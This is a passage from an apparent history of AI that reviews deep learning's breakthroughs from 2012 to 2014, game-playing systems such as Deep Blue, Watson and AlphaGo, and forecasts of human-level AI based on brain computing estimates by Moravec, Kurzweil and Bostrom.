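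Support vector machines became popular for classification. Like a perceptron, a support vector machine separates two groups of examples with a straight boundary, but it picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It handles problems such as exclusive-or by using combinations of the inputs. With the product of the two inputs added as a third input, the rule "x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is greater than 0.5" gets all four cases right. Training has one best solution, which an algorithm can reliably find, whereas backpropagation can settle on weights that no small change improves even though much better ones exist.

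These advantages made neural networks look old-fashioned. In the Communications of the ACM commentary, a vision researcher who had been a sceptic repeats a joke from those years that having "neural networks" in a paper's title reduced its chance of acceptance at NIPS, a conference that had grown up around the subject. In 2014, Bostrom still presented neural networks as one family of methods among many and said he did not mean to elevate them above the others. By then, mathematicians had shown that many of these methods were special cases of a common framework. Bostrom's account was a reasonable summary of the previous twenty years, but he did not indicate that neural networks were about to overtake the other methods.

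### The 2012 ImageNet result

The data came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton who was hardly thinking about neural networks. She had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied sets of pictures, and in 2007 she started to build a far larger one. Understanding AI reports that a mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far". Her team calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label the images. The team finished in two years by using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring people online to do small tasks. The finished dataset, ImageNet, had more than 14 million labelled images in about 22,000 categories.

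From 2010 Li's team ran an annual contest on part of ImageNet. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and tested them on 150,000 others. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Programs using support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but results improved so little between the two years that Li wondered if she had lost her bet.

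Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) entered a neural network with 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. Its first five layers were convolutional, so each applied the same small filters at every position in the image. This let a layer detect the same edge anywhere in the image with far fewer weights than an ordinary layer would need. Three ordinary layers then combined the results. LeCun's networks had worked in much the same way, but one he described in 1998 had only 60,000 parameters.

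Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. To stop the network from memorising the photographs, the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies and randomly switched off half the units in two of its layers at each step. They used units that pass on any positive total unchanged, as in the example above. In a test on smaller images, a network with these units learned six times as fast as one with traditional units.

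| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, using features designed by people | 26.2% |
| One neural network | 18.2% |
| Five networks averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven networks averaged, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

Comparing the error rates of 15.3% and 26.2% slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had been trained on about 15 million images. However, the runner-up also averaged several classifiers, and a single network beat the runner-up by eight percentage points.

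The three also wrote that all their experiments suggested their results would improve if they simply waited for faster graphics processors and larger datasets. The error did fall by a further factor of three by 2015, according to the epilogue of the reprinted *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. But the epilogue credits this to more layers and many technical advances as well as better hardware, so waiting would not have been enough.

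### DeepMind's Atari player

Photographs used for training come with labels, but a machine that has to act usually gets only an occasional reward. Learning from such rewards is called reinforcement learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company, used it to train a convolutional network on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

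The input was the last four frames of the game, reduced to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. The network estimated the total future reward for each possible joystick action, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose an action earns 1 point, the network's estimate for the best next action is 4, and rewards lose a tenth of their value at each step. The target for the first action is then 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the network's estimate for that action was 3, backpropagation adjusts the weights to bring it closer to 4.6. With repeated updates, the estimates for earlier actions gradually come to include the later rewards they led to.

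Successive frames of a game are almost identical, which makes them poor training examples. The program therefore stored the latest million frames and learned from random samples of them. It had no built-in information about the objects on the screen, whereas rival methods relied on features that people had designed for Atari games.

The team compared the network's scores with those of random play and of an expert human player who had practiced each game for about two hours. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the random and human scores the network covered.

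| Game | Random play | Network | Human | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The network beat the human at three games and was far behind at three others. Mnih and colleagues explained that the games it played badly require long-term strategy. They called its play at Beam Rider close to human, although it reached only 53% of the human level. The human was not equally strong at every game either, and typically lost at Pong by three points.

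The team used the same network design and learning procedure for all seven games, apart from one small setting in Space Invaders. But it trained a separate network for each game, and one that had mastered Pong could not play Breakout. Each trained network was therefore still narrow AI, though the method that produced it was fairly general. That generality mattered because researchers had widely dismissed a similar earlier success, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, as a special case.

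*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, calls getting from pixels to actions in this way a major achievement. It also notes that a few Atari games stayed difficult for years. In 2020, a system with an extra controller to manage the learning in different games succeeded on a standard set of 57 games.

### Neural translation

Language was a harder test, because sentences vary in length and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. The standard translation programs of 2014 were statistical. They used texts in two languages to estimate which phrases corresponded and how likely one phrase was to follow another.

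In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le replaced all this with two neural networks trained together. One, the encoder, read the English sentence a word at a time and turned it into a fixed-length list of numbers. The other, the decoder, turned these numbers into a French sentence, also a word at a time. *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2015) gives the method's formula for the probability of a whole translation, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the original sentence and the words already produced. If the words of a three-word translation have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the translation has a probability of 0.36. Training raises this product for translations written by people.

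The three researchers tested the system on a public English–French dataset. They scored its translations using BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with a human translator's.

| System | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Statistical phrase-based system | 33.3 |
| Neural networks alone | 34.8 |
| Neural networks choosing among the statistical system's 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |

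The networks won by only 1.5 points, though they were penalized for words outside their vocabulary. The combined score came close to the previous best but did not beat it. In scores alone, this was a much smaller success than the one in vision. It was remarkable because a new method with very little built-in knowledge of language had matched one that specialists had refined for years. The new method also handled long sentences well.

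Compressing every sentence into a list of numbers of the same length was an obvious weakness. In the same year Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced "attention", which lets the decoder use all the words of the original and learn which to weight most heavily for each new word. Attention later became the central component of large language models, which also produce text a word or part of a word at a time. Hardly anyone in 2014 expected a translation method to lead to a machine that could hold a conversation, write programs and answer examination questions.

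### How expectations changed

By the end of 2014, researchers had used versions of one method to recognise photographs, play video games and translate French. They had changed the structure of the network for each task far more than the way it learned. Before 2012, a forecaster could reasonably have assumed that each ability would need its own methods and specialists. The method's performance also tended to improve with more data and computing power, both of which were becoming cheaper. The expert systems of the 1980s, by contrast, had become harder to manage as they grew.

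Specialists did not accept this at once. When Krizhevsky presented the ImageNet result in Florence in October 2012, LeCun stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". The former sceptic recalls in Communications of the ACM that others in the room were impressed but debated whether the method could do more than label whole images and whether other groups could repeat it. Both questions were sensible, given the field's experience with early demonstrations. Within a year or two, other laboratories had reproduced the success and extended it to finding objects within a picture.

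The surprise was greatest outside the small group that had kept working on neural networks. Li remembers that most of her colleagues thought of them as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". A reader of Understanding AI who had spent more than thirty years in symbolic AI commented that he had never thought they could do more than recognise characters. Such memories may be exaggerated, because people who were wrong make for a better story. But they are consistent with the contest entries, which included no deep neural networks in 2010 or 2011.

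Another reader argued that the sceptics had been right at the time, because neural networks did not work well until researchers combined them with enough data and fast graphics processors. This is a fair judgement of the networks of 2005, but it was still a mistake to conclude that the method itself had reached its limit, as Dreyfus had concluded about digital computers.

Even deep learning's proponents published modest forecasts. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better image recognition and wrote that their network was still many orders of magnitude smaller than the part of the human brain that recognises objects. Mnih and colleagues claimed only to have shown that their method could master difficult Atari games. Neither paper gave a date for human-level machine intelligence, and two years of results would have been a poor basis for one. Researchers knew that larger networks and more data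 helped, but they did not start measuring the effect systematically until later in the decade.

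## What AI systems could and could not do in 2014

The deep learning results of 2012 to 2014 came from laboratories, while most of the AI that people encountered in those years, whether in televised contests, on telephones or in offices, used older methods. Anyone judging the field in 2014 would have looked first at its famous victories in games.

### Machines against champions

In his 2014 book, Bostrom surveyed how well computers played twelve games. The table covers seven of them, with his errors corrected.

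| Game | System | Method | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers (draughts) | Chinook, 1994 | Search, with a database of endgames | World champion |
| Backgammon | TD-Gammon, 1992 | Neural network trained by playing itself | Close to the best players; later programs surpassed them |
| Othello | Logistello, 1997 | Search, with scoring learned from past games | Beat the world champion 6–0 |
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | Search on special hardware | Beat the world champion 3.5–2.5 |
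| *Jeopardy!* | Watson, 2011 | Text search and evidence scoring | Beat two of the best players |
| Poker | Several programs, by 2014 | Approximations to an unbeatable strategy | Superhuman in some variants, slightly below the best in full-table Texas hold 'em |
| Go | Zen, 2012 | Random playouts guided by search | Very strong amateur |

Bostrom dated Watson's victory to 2010, but the match took place in early 2011, and PBS's *Watson Wins* (2011) reported the result that February. He also wrote that Chinook beat the reigning checkers champion in 1994, but the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six drawn games, and Chinook took the title by default. Bostrom dated the solving of checkers to 2002, but Chinook's makers finished it in 2007, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

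The backgammon program TD-Gammon was unusual among game programs in the 1990s because it taught itself to judge positions. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had a neural network estimate the chance of winning from each position and play against itself. The program adjusted each estimate towards the next one, as DeepMind's Atari player later did, and the last estimate towards the result of the game. After about 1.5 million games of self-play, a later version lost to a leading player by a single point over 40 games. Similar attempts at chess and Go were much less successful, possibly because dice force a backgammon program to try a wide variety of positions.

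### Deep Blue

A chess program searches a tree of moves and replies, and scores the position at the end of each branch. Suppose one move allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to the program. The opponent will choose the second reply, so the move is worth −5. If another move is worth 0 at worst, the program should play that one, even though it gives up the chance of +3.

The same reasoning lets the program skip many positions. Once it has found a move worth 0, if one reply to another move leads to −5, it can ignore all the other replies to that second move. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking twelve half-moves ahead (six by each player) gives more than 10¹⁸ sequences. Deep Blue could examine only about 23 billion positions in three minutes, but it could still search to that depth by skipping irrelevant branches.

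In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the chess machine they built at IBM. A computer with 30 processors searched the first part of the tree of possible moves and passed the resulting positions to 480 chess chips, which searched the last few half-moves. In three minutes the machine searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 half-moves. It followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks, much further, sometimes to nearly 40 half-moves by the team's estimate.

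Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of its match against Kasparov. In quiet positions it came close to 200 million, the speed popular accounts usually give. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compares that figure with two a second for Kasparov. The machine's chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions a second, but many were often idle because it was difficult to divide the search evenly among so many of them.

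Deep Blue's chips scored a position by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on a file with no enemy pawn. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, its team more than doubled the number of chips. But the team judged the search already good enough, so it spent most of the time before the rematch on the scoring, with a grandmaster's help. The usual description of Deep Blue as "brute force" leaves out this work on scoring.

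Even Kasparov, the world's best player, could not tell from the computer's moves alone what sort of process had produced them. He said that he saw glimpses of true intelligence in some of them, and one strange move in the first game particularly unsettled him. According to Distillations, one of the engineers revealed long afterwards that the program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard had picked one at random.

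This ability was of no use outside chess. Each chip generated moves with an eight-by-eight array of circuits matching the squares of a chessboard, and the engineers could not add a new chess pattern without making a new chip. Tree search was more widely useful, and the checkers and Othello programs also relied on it. But it failed at Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves per turn. Looking four half-moves ahead gives about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go, and nobody knew how to score a Go position by adding up patterns.

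### Watson

*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show with clues on almost any subject, often involving wordplay. Contestants compete to buzz in first and lose money for wrong answers, so they need to judge how sure they are. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) found in *Building Watson* that IBM's earlier question-answering program, developed over six years, got only 13% of the clues right. Databases were also little help, because IBM's Watson could look up the answer directly for fewer than 2% of clues.

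The team designed Watson to generate many possible answers and test each one. Watson first analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer it needed. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts for several hundred candidates. The team aimed to have the right answer among the top 250 for 85% of clues. No later step could recover an answer missed at this stage. A quick filter then cut the list to about 100.

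Watson next looked for evidence about each remaining candidate and ran more than 50 scoring programs on it. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", it might find the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted shared words would rate Ford and Nixon almost equally. Another program compared the grammar of the clue with that of the sentence and scored Nixon higher, because he received the pardon. Others checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, Watson could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and keep Cervantes.

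Finally, Watson combined the scores for each candidate answer into a probability that the answer was right. It had learned from about 25,000 old clues with known answers how much weight to give each score. It pressed the buzzer only if the best candidate's probability was above a threshold, which varied with the state of the game.

By 2010 IBM's Watson could answer the 70% of Jeopardy! clues it was most confident about and get roughly 85% of them right. In his 74 consecutive wins, Ken Jennings answered 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right. This comparison understates Jennings's performance, because he had to beat two opponents to the buzzer to answer, while Watson was tested without a buzzer.

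In the televised match Watson won $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Oberman (2011) reported in *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs* that Watson won by repeatedly beating them to the buzzer, so the scores partly measure reaction time. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned beforehand that a few games, with large bets on single clues, would not reliably measure how well Watson answered questions. Watson famously answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Unlike a person, it treated the category as one more piece of evidence instead of a rule.

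Watson's method transferred to other quizzes after more engineering. In 2008 the team tried it on questions from a research contest with simpler wording. It got about 35% right at first and over 60% after the team spent a few weeks adding components made for that contest and retraining the scoring. By 2010 the figures were 51% before adaptation and 67% after. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2011) described the general procedure for such adaptations, which involved new components, extensive experiments and detailed analysis of errors.

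Medicine was much harder for Watson. IBM announced medical uses shortly after the match, but four years later the predicted revolution had not happened, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* later found that Watson's cancer advice came entirely from specialists who had laboriously told it how to treat particular kinds of patient, much as people had built expert systems in the 1970s. Old broadcasts supply thousands of quiz clues, each with one short answer that somebody has already written down. Cancer care supplies far fewer right answers to learn from, because nobody knows what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

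### AI in everyday use

The AI that affected most people in 2014 was less conspicuous. Bostrom's examples include spam filters, route-finders, credit card fraud checks and mail-sorting machines. He thought Google's search engine was arguably the greatest AI system yet built. The table gives one measurement from around 2014 for each of five harder tasks.

| Task | Measured result | Typical failure |
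|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Baidu's Deep Speech got 16% of words wrong in recorded telephone conversations (2014) | Noise, strong accents, people talking at once |
| Translation | The best English–French system scored about 37 out of 100 on BLEU (2014) | Wrong pronouns and garbled word order |
| Face recognition | Facebook's DeepFace judged 97.4% of pairs of photographs correctly; people managed 97.5% (2014) | Poor light, odd angles, very large databases |
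| Driving | Google reported 341 occasions in 424,000 miles when a test driver had to take over (2014–15) | Heavy rain, snow, roads without detailed maps |
| Robotics | Three of 23 teams finished all eight tasks in a DARPA disaster-response contest, the fastest in 44 minutes (2015) | Falling over, slow and clumsy handling |

In 2014, an AI system could be useful and still be far from reliable. Deep Speech got 19% of words wrong in noisy recordings but less than 7% in clear ones, which was good enough for dictating a message in a quiet room. Translation programs worked on one sentence at a time, so they often could not identify what "it" referred to, but readers could usually get the gist.

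DeepFace's near-human score was for deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. An automated border gate does something similar when it compares a traveller with one passport photograph. Searching for a stranger in a large collection is much harder. The US State Department's system held over 75 million photographs. If a program wrongly matched just one pair in 100,000, a search of that collection would produce about 750 false matches.

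Google's cars drove about 1,250 miles on average between reported interventions. That was a great advance on the slow road-following vehicles of the 1980s, but someone still had to sit behind the wheel. In the DARPA contest, robots had to perform tasks such as opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Human operators helped them by remote control, but many robots still fell over.

Automated trading showed what could happen when a program's built-in assumption stopped being true. On 6 May 2010, a large seller's program set its pace by the volume of trading, assuming that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. But other programs were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. Shares lost about a trillion dollars in value before an automatic five-second halt allowed prices to stabilise. The programs,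 which Bostrom points out were not particularly intelligent, had no way to detect that the situation no longer made sense.

### "As soon as it works"

John McCarthy complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." This habit makes AI seem to have achieved less than it has. Theorem proving, for example, was the field's first success, and by 2014 chip manufacturers routinely used theorem provers to check their designs, but few people thought of these programs as AI.

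The complaint is only partly fair. People stopped being impressed by chess programs partly because they got used to them, and partly for the good reason that Deep Blue had won without general intelligence. A forecaster should count chess as progress, but not on every ability that people once thought chess required.

McCarthy's remark does not fit the systems of 2025 and 2026 well. Chatbots work and hundreds of millions of people use them, yet people still call them AI. Companies even attach the label to ordinary software, whereas in the late 1980s firms had dropped it because it put customers off. Whether people call a technology AI therefore seems to depend on the reputation of the name as well as on whether the technology works.

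### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that seeing and moving feel effortless because animals have perfected them over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Bostrom quotes, similarly thought that AI could do essentially everything that requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do without it.

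Knuth exaggerated AI's success at tasks that require thinking. No program in 2014 could plan a scientific study, argue a legal case or write a good history book. The paradox seems stronger than it is because people usually illustrate it with formal puzzles, which suit computers, and everyday physical skills, which do not. These examples leave out tasks that are hard for both people and machines.

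By 2025–26 it was only half true. Neural networks could recognise objects and transcribe speech very well, and driverless cars carried paying passengers in several American cities. Reasoning had also advanced. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Robots had improved too, but still could not tidy an unfamiliar house as dependably as a person. The supply of training examples explains this pattern at least as well as evolution does, because the internet contains enormous numbers of pictures and sentences but hardly any records of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

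### AI-complete problems

Many researchers believed that some tasks were "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. The usual examples were common sense and understanding language. The argument for language was that a sentence can be about anything, so understanding it may require any kind of knowledge. Readers of Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, for example, have to know the sizes of toy boxes and playpens. Bostrom concluded that a machine that understood language as well as an adult could in all likelihood also do everything else people can do, or that its builders would be "but a very short step" from one that could.

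The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for certain hard problems. They have proved that a fast method for any one of these would give a fast method for a class of others. Nobody has proved anything similar about language, so calling it AI-complete was an informed guess.

Large language models have partly confirmed the guess. Training on text enabled them to converse, write programs, solve mathematical problems and answer questions in law and medicine. Watson's abilities were far narrower, since it could only answer quiz questions. But a model that discusses plumbing fluently cannot repair a pipe, and the models of 2025–26 still made mistakes on long projects that a competent employee would avoid. These failures could mean either that language is not AI-complete or that the models do not yet understand it as well as an adult does. No result can decide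 between these explanations unless someone defines full understanding in advance.

Bostrom also speculated that general reasoning, like chess, might turn out to depend on a surprisingly simple algorithm. He compared this with astronomy, where the Earth-centred system grew more and more complicated until Copernicus proposed a simpler one. This speculation now looks like one of his better guesses. Watson needed more than 100 separate techniques to answer quiz questions, whereas a language model learns most of what it can do from the single task of predicting the next piece of text. However, this training takes vast amounts of data and computing power.

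### The Go forecast

Go players rank strong amateurs in dan, and a difference of one dan is worth roughly one extra stone at the start of the game. In 2012 the program Zen reached 6 dan in fast games. Go programs had recently been gaining about one dan a year, and Bostrom wrote that if this continued, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade".

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Go programs therefore reached this level about five years earlier than forecast, while chess programs had taken thirty years longer than Simon predicted.

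The calculation had problems even before AlphaGo. Amateur ranks usually end at 7 dan, and nine professional ranks follow, so there are ten steps from 6 dan to the top. Bostrom may have arrived at a decade by counting these steps, but professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones. In March 2012 Zen beat a well-known professional, Masaki Takemiya, with a head start of four stones. Improving by one stone a year, a program would have caught up with him in about 2016.

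The trend in computer Go did not lead to that date. In 2013 and 2014 the best programs still needed a four-stone handicap to beat professionals. The earlier gains had come mostly from Monte Carlo tree search, introduced around 2006. A program using this method plays many partly random games from the current position to the end, counts the wins, and spends more time on the moves that do best, so it does not have to score unfinished positions. The gain of one dan a year reflected a few years of progress with this one method, and by 2014 it seemed to be slowing.

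AlphaGo added deep learning. One neural network learned from 30 million positions in human games to suggest promising moves, then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position, which gave AlphaGo a good way of scoring positions that earlier Go programs had lacked. The search used the first network to decide which moves to examine and the second, along with quick playouts, to judge the resulting positions. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

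The trend also did not account for money or hardware. Individuals and small groups had written most of the earlier programs. DeepMind, which Google owned, ran AlphaGo on more than 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors for a match against the European champion in October 2015.

The ImageNet result in autumn 2012 was a clue to AlphaGo's design, since a Go board resembles a small image, though a forecaster that year could hardly have predicted the design itself. By December 2014, a few months after Bostrom's book came out, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had trained a network that predicted experts' moves 55% of the time. Bostrom had made his forecast conditional on the rate of improvement continuing, but extrapolating from past results could not show how likely that was.

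## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Bostrom extrapolated his Go forecast from a few years of results in one game. Other forecasters extrapolated the amount of computing that a given sum of money buys, which had a much longer and steadier record. They estimated when a computer would process information as fast as a human brain, and used that date as a guide to when machines might match human intelligence.

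The forecaster first estimates how many operations the brain performs each second, then finds out how many a machine at a chosen price can perform today. Dividing the first number by the second gives the gap, and a doubling time turns the gap into a date:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's rate ÷ machine's rate)

If the brain is 1,000 times as fast as the machine, the machine needs about ten doublings in speed to match it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At 18 months per doubling, that takes about 15 years.

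Forecasters usually take the doubling time from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Forecasters have since also used the term for growth in chip speed and in computing power per dollar, which do not always grow at the same rate.

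### Moravec's three estimates

Hans Moravec first compared the computing power of brains and computers as a graduate student at Stanford. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off once a millisecond, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits a second. By the same measure, the PDP-10 computer used in AI laboratories processed at most about 10⁷ bits a second. He put the difference at a factor of about a million and blamed it for much of the field's disappointing progress.

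For $1,000 Moravec could buy parts for a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so the million machines needed to match a human brain would cost a billion dollars. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected the new market for microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold in the five after that. This would bring the cost of matching a human brain down to a million dollars by about 1986.

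In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec based his estimate instead on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and had written vision programs that did similar work. He put the retina at 10⁹ operations a second and the whole brain at 10¹³. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach the whole-brain figure before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030.

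His third estimate was ten times higher. The table follows the calculation in Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect one edge or movement in an image | From robot vision programs | 100 instructions |
| Process one image as the retina does | 100 × 1 million detections | 10⁸ instructions |
| Keep up with the eye | 10⁸ × 10 images a second | 10⁹ a second |
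| Scale up to the whole brain | 10⁹ × 100,000 (the ratio of their sizes) | 10¹⁴ a second |

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the brain, matters most. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons, but he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by number would give only 10¹², a hundredth of his result. Scaling by volume makes sense if larger neurons do more computing, but nobody knew whether they do.

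Moravec thought that chess supported the higher figure. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated that an ordinary computer would need about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second to match Deep Blue's chess chips, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This barely tests his estimate, because he had no independent evidence for that fraction and could have found a tenth or a thousandth just as plausible.

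Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030, but he expected human-level robots to come later. His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date when robots will begin to rival human intelligence.

### Kurzweil and Bostrom

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Edge's *The Singularity* records his claim that $1,000 would buy this much computing, and the 1999 book put the date at about 2019. His estimate of the brain's speed was 200 times Moravec's, but his date was about ten years earlier because he believed that the doubling time of computing power was itself shrinking, as part of what he called the "law of accelerating returns".

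*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the requirement to 10¹⁶ and predicted that supercomputers would meet it by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. Kurzweil thought good software models of human intelligence would follow in the mid-2020s. He placed the "Singularity", a term the novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised in a 1993 essay, at around 2045 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2015).

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated the human brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower figure was Moravec's. For the upper one, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result from 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Assuming that computing power would double every 12 to 18 months, he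 expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for comparable machines of their own.

He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. For the software, his "wild guess" was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that the paper had set out only the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought superintelligence by that date was less than 50% likely.

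### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would avoid the problem of writing the software. Engineers would scan a preserved brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, convert the scan into a model, and run the model on a computer. They would need to know how each type of cell behaves, but not how billions of cells together produce thought.

Emulating a brain takes much more computing power than only matching its results, because the computer must also reproduce the brain's parts. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second comes to only 1,000 for each neuron. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was assuming efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of a thousand neurons at a time.

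In 2005 IBM and a Swiss institute started the Blue Brain project to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, on a computer performing 2.28 × 10¹³ operations a second. Bostrom calculated in a postscript that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. His figure corresponds to a million columns, or ten billion neurons. It would be ten times as high for the 100 billion neurons assumed in his original paper. In a 2008 roadmap, he and Anders Sandberg considered even finer levels of detail, some of which needed 10²⁵ operations a second or more.

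Scanning has been a bigger obstacle than computing power. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is.

### How much the inputs matter

The table starts from Bostrom's supercomputer of December 1997 and shows when its successors would match the brain under different assumptions.

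| Brain's operations a second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2022 | 2033 | 2045 |

A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power is about ten doublings, so it moves the date by 15 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. The price of the machine has a similar effect. Moravec's supercomputer of 1988 cost 10,000 times as much as his personal computer, which is about 13 doublings, or 20 years. An error in the doubling time moves the date more when the target is further away. Going from the fastest to the slowest growth in the table moves the date by six years for the lowest brain estimate and by 23 years for the highest.

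This made the method attractive, because a critic who thought Moravec's estimate was a thousand times too low would still have to expect brain-like hardware in the first half of the century. However, the table gives dates only for hardware, and the formula leaves out the time needed to write the software, which could be anywhere from two to two hundred years.

### The missing program

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, made this objection at once. In his 1976 *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that even a billion times the existing processing power might not produce human-level intelligence with the ideas then available. He thought existing computers could probably achieve it if somebody programmed them well enough, but he conceded that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

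McCarthy's best point was that Moravec's claim could be tested on existing computers. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and lacked only speed. But a slow computer can do the same calculation as a fast one if it has more time. Using Moravec's own figures, McCarthy calculated that a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process a single image completely, and that a newer model would need about nine hours. If the claim was true, someone could demonstrate it on one picture, but nobody had done so.

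Moravec answered with an analogy to flight. Engineers struggled for years to fly with weak engines, but with enough power almost anything will fly, and they learned most of their aerodynamics after they had aircraft to experiment with. He predicted that faster computers would similarly help researchers find the necessary software, by letting them try methods that had been too slow to test and improve those that worked.

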